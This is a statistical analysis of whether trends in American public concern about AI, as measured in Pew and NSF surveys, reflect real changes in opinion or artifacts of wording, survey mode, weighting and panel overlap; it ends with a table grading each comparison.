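Weighting to a target for party within age groups could affect trends among young adults, because it may have shifted the balance of young Republicans and Democrats in the weighted sample even if nobody changed party. The effect is probably small. If the Democratic share of young adults rose by 10 points and the Republican share fell by 10, and concern was 10 points higher among young Democrats than young Republicans, concern among all young adults would rise by 1 point.

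The response rate among invited panelists also fell, from 91% in August 2024 to 86% in June 2026. Even if the additional 5% of panelists who didn't respond would all have given some answer other than "fewer jobs", the 2026 figure would be about 67% instead of 71%, still above the 64% in 2024. Any realistic pattern of refusals would have a much smaller effect, so the lower response rate can't explain the rise.

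### Testing the rise from 64% to 71%

The simple formula for two separate samples, √(1.6² + 1.8²), gives a margin of error of 2.4 points for the change. The estimated rise of 7 points therefore has a 95% range from 4.6 to 9.4.

Two refinements make little difference:

- Pew's published margins apply to a share of 50%, where sampling error is largest. At 64% and 71% the margin for the change is about 2.2 points.
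- Pew rounds its percentages, so the rise before rounding could be anything from 6 to 8 points. Even 6 is well outside the margin.

If opinion hadn't changed, a 7-point difference would turn up by chance less than once in ten million pairs of surveys, so something other than chance produced the rise. The test can't show whether the cause was a change in opinion or the missing definition and the shorter run of earlier questions. These differences between the surveys would have to account for more than 4 of the 7 points for the remaining rise to fall within the margin of error.

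### Testing the rise among under-30s

The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 47% in June 2025 to 55% in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) gives the margins of error for age groups in the June 2026 wave, and Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) gives the 2025 margins.

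| Age | 2025: people, concern | 2026: people, concern | Change | Margin for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 761, 47% ± 4.2 | 569, 55% ± 4.7 | +8 | 6.3 |
| 30–49 | 1,785, 48% ± 2.6 | 1,256, 51% ± 3.1 | +3 | 4.0 |
| 50–64 | 1,261, 52% ± 3.1 | 902, 47% ± 3.5 | −5 | 4.7 |
| 65 and over | 1,196, 56% ± 3.1 | 756, 59% ± 3.9 | +3 | 5.0 |

The rise among under-30s is slightly larger than its margin of error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would appear by chance a little over 1% of the time.

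The change from 2025 to 2026 can still be statistically significant even though the two ranges overlap, with the 2025 range ending at 51.2% and the 2026 range starting at 50.3%. For the true figures to meet in the overlap, the 2025 sample would have to be too low and the 2026 sample too high, which is less likely than either error alone.

The table contains four tests, and with four independent tests at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one will pass by luck is about 19%. A common correction is to require stronger evidence from each test, which here widens the under-30s' margin of error to 8.0 points, exactly the size of their rise. That is probably too strict, because concern among under-30s had also risen 8 points the year before, so there was a reason to look at that group before the 2026 results came in.

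The 5-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 is weaker evidence of a real change. It barely exceeds its margin of error, fails the stricter test, and could be as small as 4 points before rounding.

The strongest result in the table is the change in the gap between these two groups. Under-30s were 5 points less concerned than people aged 50 to 64 in 2025 and 8 points more concerned in 2026. That 13-point swing has a margin of error of 7.9 points, so the two groups almost certainly moved relative to each other, at least in how they answered.

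### When the same people answer both surveys

The calculations so far assume that the two samples contain different people. But Pew draws each wave from the same panel, so some people answer both surveys.

Suppose Pew's 2024 sample happened to include slightly too many pessimists. If some of them also answered in 2026, that sample would lean the same way, and part of the error would cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other. The true margin for the change is therefore smaller than the simple formula gives. The size of the correction depends on how many people answered twice and how consistent they were:

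margin = √(m₁² + m₂² − 2 × r × s × m₁ × m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins, and r is the correlation between a person's two answers. The overlap s is the number of people who answered both surveys, divided by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. If nobody answered both, s is zero and the simple formula is right.

Pew hasn't published how many people answered its AI questions in more than one survey, but the sizes of other waves allow a rough estimate. In July 2024 Pew invited 12,188 panelists to a survey, probably nearly the whole panel, and in August it invited 5,961 to the one with the jobs question. In 2026 it invited 11,184 to a wave in May, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), and 4,069 to the one with the jobs question in June. So each AI wave went to between a third and a half of the panel. If Pew had picked them at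 random and nobody had left in between, about 1,700 people would have answered the jobs question twice. The real number is probably lower, because people leave and Pew recruits new members about once a year.

With 1,700 people answering in both years and a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the margin of error for the change on the jobs question falls from 2.4 points to 2.2. For under-30s on the concern question, an overlap of about 200 people would lower it from 6.3 to 5.8. These corrections are small, and they always reduce the margin if people's answers are at all consistent between years. A change that passes the simple test would therefore pass the exact one too, but one that narrowly fails might be worth checking with the exact test.

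Some pollsters avoid the problem by excluding past participants. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a U.S. survey that did this, asking the same questions in 2021 and 2023. The simple formula is right for that survey, but interviewing the same people twice would have made the comparison more precise, because differences between people would partly cancel out.

### Did the groups change, or the meaning?

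Researchers usually check for a composition effect by holding the size of each group fixed and seeing how much of the change remains. Pew's 2025 report has the data to do this for how often people interact with AI.

| How often people interact with AI | More concerned than excited, June 2025 | Share of adults, August 2024 | Share of adults, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several times a day or more | 42% | 27% | 31% |
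| About once a day or several times a week | 45% | 30% | 32% |
| Less often | 62% | 43% | 38% |

If concern within each AI-use group had been the same in 2024 as in 2025, the change in group sizes alone would have lowered national concern from 51.5% to 50.5%. Pew's figure fell from 51% to 50%, so people's greater use of AI could account for the whole drop, with no change in concern within any group.

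Like the earlier composition example, this assumes that new users start to answer like existing users after they begin using AI. But people may instead lose their fear of AI first and then start using it. In that case, holding group sizes fixed would hide a real shift in opinion.

Kikuchi and colleagues' results for June 2026 show roughly how much chatbot users and other adults differ in concern. In that wave, 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited used chatbots for health, as did 34% of all adults. This implies that about 32% of people who used chatbots for health were more concerned than excited, compared with about 62% of everyone else. If other chatbot users are similar, growth in use has been pulling the national figure down, and concern has risen somewhat among users, non-users or both since 2023, even though the national figure has stayed flat.

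A change in what people mean by "AI" is harder to check. For waves before 2026, a reader can only check whether Pew kept the same definition.

### Jobs and automation from 1983 to 2018

The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) survey series on whether automation will create more jobs than it eliminates shows how a comparison across years can fail. Between the NSF's last survey in 2003 and Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 update, the share of respondents who agreed that it would fell 12 points, and the share who answered "don't know" rose 18 points.

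In *Trend across time*, Zhang and Dafoe give three possible reasons for the difference in results: the new terms, the move from telephone to online interviews, and a real change of opinion. They suggest the new terms may matter because AI could affect more of the economy than factory automation, so people may be less sure what it will do.

The move from phone to online surveys probably explains most of the rise in "don't know". The NSF's question lists only four degrees of agreement, so people on the phone presumably had to volunteer that they had no opinion. About a quarter of the 2018 sample gave that answer, so it was almost certainly shown on the screen. In Schuman and Presser's experiment, offering "no opinion" raised the share who chose it by 23 points, so an 18-point rise here is not surprising.

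Zhang and Dafoe cite two studies that found more "don't know" answers online than by telephone and two that found no such effect. But judging by their titles, the latter two compared web surveys with postal ones. Neither kind of survey has an interviewer, so these studies are weak evidence about the effect of moving away from the telephone.

Moving the poll online could also have lowered agreement, because people should be less likely to agree with almost any statement when there is no interviewer, whatever they think about jobs.

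A fourth difference, beyond the three reasons, is that the method of choosing respondents probably changed along with the method of interviewing them. Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix A* describes how the pollster matched online respondents to a reference sample and then weighted them by factors including how they had voted in 2016.

Leaving out people who didn't know removes some of the problem. The 2018 figures imply that about 35% to 39% of Americans agreed in 2003 and 6% or 7% didn't know. Among people who took a side, agreement fell by 6 or 7 points, about half the published drop. New terms, the absence of an interviewer and a real change in opinion could each explain this smaller drop.

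To separate the effects of wording and survey mode, Zhang and Dafoe could have randomly assigned people to the old or new wording, by telephone or online. The table shows possible results if agreement had been 39% in 2003. The figures are invented except for the 27%, which Zhang and Dafoe found for the version with no time frame.

| Agree that it will create more jobs | Telephone | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
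| "Computers and factory automation" | 36% | 31% |
| "Automation and AI" | 32% | 27% |

In this example, moving online lowers agreement by 5 points and the new terms lower it by 4. Asking the old question by telephone repeats the 2003 survey exactly, so the 36% agreement in that group represents a real fall of 3 points. But with 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for that 36% would be about 4 points, before counting the error in the 2003 survey. A study the size of Zhang and Dafoe's could have detected a large real change but not one of 3 points.

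The design also works only if it is run when the wording changes. Running it in 2026 would measure the effect the wording has now, when "AI" suggests a chatbot to many people.

### Running the old and new wording together

Pollsters can improve a question without losing the trend by asking a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one. The old version continues the series, the new one starts another, and the difference between their results shows the effect of the new wording.

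Splitting a sample between two wordings makes each estimate less precise. If Pew had shown its old definition to half of the June 2026 sample, each half would have had a margin of error of 2.5 points instead of 1.8. That is precise enough for the national trend. For under-30s, the margin for the change since 2025 would have been about 7.9 points, so their 8-point rise would only just have exceeded it.

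No AI poll appears to have used this method to connect an old question to a new one. Zhang and Dafoe came closest. One of their four random groups saw the statement without a time frame, as in the NSF's version, but all four groups read the new terms. Pew often splits its samples, but for a different purpose. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Wave 187* (2026), half the respondents answered questions about using Claude, Copilot and Character.ai and the other half about using Gemini, Meta AI and Grok, which kept the survey shorter.

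### Interviewing the same people again

If a pollster surveys the same people again, a change in the results can't come from having drawn a different sample. The pollster can also see who changed their mind, which two national percentages can't show. A 7-point rise in pessimism could mean that 7% of people became pessimistic and nobody became more hopeful, or that 20% became pessimistic and 13% became more hopeful.

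Surveying the same people twice measures change much more precisely than surveying two separate samples. If 3,488 people all answered the jobs question twice, with 12% switching to "fewer jobs" and 5% switching away from it, the margin of error for the 7-point rise would be about 1.3 points. With two separate samples of that size, it would be about 2.2 points.

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, surveys the same people repeatedly to study how Americans use and view AI. For its *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, it invited people who had taken part in all five earlier surveys. Makridis also followed the same workers through several waves of Gallup's panel.

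The main drawback of interviewing the same people repeatedly is that some drop out, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a small study of AI in museums, is a clear example. It began with 23 interviewees in 2023 and had 19 by 2026. Both collection researchers in the group left before the 2025 interviews, and one had been among the strongest opponents of AI. Resistance seemed to soften afterward, perhaps partly because that person was no longer in the group.

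The museum researchers also warn of panel conditioning and say that people interviewed every year may tell a tidy story of personal growth. A fixed group also gets older. People who were 18 to 29 in 2021 were 23 to 34 by 2026, so re-interviewing them would show how that generation changed but would miss people who turned 18 after 2021.

Pew could use its existing panel to check whether the same young adults became more worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (August 2024) describes a similar analysis of people who had answered both Wave 146 and Wave 151. Only about 200 people under 30 are likely to have answered in both 2025 and 2026, though, so the analysis would miss anything but a large change.

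### Fixing the meaning of "AI"

A pollster can also describe AI in the same words every time, so that people in different years have roughly the same thing in mind. Pew did this from December 2022 to June 2025. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen does it in more detail. The introductions to its *AI Trends Wave2 Survey* and the sixth survey both define "AI" as language-based systems such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, as well as Siri, Apple Intelligence and Alexa.

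A description like this becomes dated, as Pew's examples of recognizing speech and pictures did. A list of brand names stays clearer, but the products themselves change. ChatGPT can do far more in 2026 than it could in 2023, so the same wording refers to a different product in each year.

The description also changes what the poll measures. If half the public thinks of chatbots and a pollster tells them about speech recognition, the answers will be comparable from year to year but less informative about how people feel about AI as they know it. To track that feeling, a pollster would do better to leave AI undefined and regularly ask people what they think of first, as Pew did in February 2026. Researchers would then have to read and sort thousands of written answers each time.

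### Grading Pew's comparisons

The table applies the five checks to the main comparisons in Pew's two series. The margins of error for age groups in 2023 and 2024 are estimates, but the changes are well beyond them unless the table notes otherwise.

| Comparison | Result | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern, all adults, 2022 to 2023 | 38% to 52% | Safe | Same question, definition and survey mode; change about seven times the margin |
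| Concern, all adults, 2023 to 2025 | 52% to 50% | Safe | Same question and definition; a few telephone interviews added; little or no change |
| Concern, under 30, 2024 to 2025 | 39% to 47% | Safe | Same question and definition; change larger than its margin of about 6 points; new weighting probably matters little |
| Concern, ages 50–64, 2023 to 2025 | 59% to 52% | Safe | Same question and definition; change larger than its margin of about 4 points |
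| Concern, all adults, 2021 to 2026 | 37% to 52% | Caveat | Wording or preamble changed at both ends, but nearly all of the rise came in 2022–2023 |
| Concern, under 30, 2025 to 2026 | 47% to 55% | Caveat | Pew dropped the definition; change only a little larger than its margin |
| Jobs, all adults, 2024 to 2026 | 64% to 71% | Caveat | Same question, but no definition and far fewer earlier questions in 2026 |
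| Jobs, under 30, 2024 to 2026 | 61% to 73% | Caveat | As for all adults; change about twice its margin |
| Concern, all adults, 2021 to 2022 | 37% to 38% | Fails | The wording changed, so a real rise or fall of a few points could be hidden |
| Concern, ages 50–64, 2025 to 2026 | 52% to 47% | Fails | Pew dropped the definition, and the change barely exceeds its margin |
| Jobs, ages 50–64, 2024 to 2026 | 69% to 72% | Fails | Change smaller than its margin of about 5 points |

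Opinion may still have changed when a comparison fails. People aged 50 to 64, for example, may well have become calmer about AI after June 2025, but these data can't show that they did.

If Pew asks the concern question first in its next wave, without a definition, as it did in June 2026, the two waves will be directly comparable.
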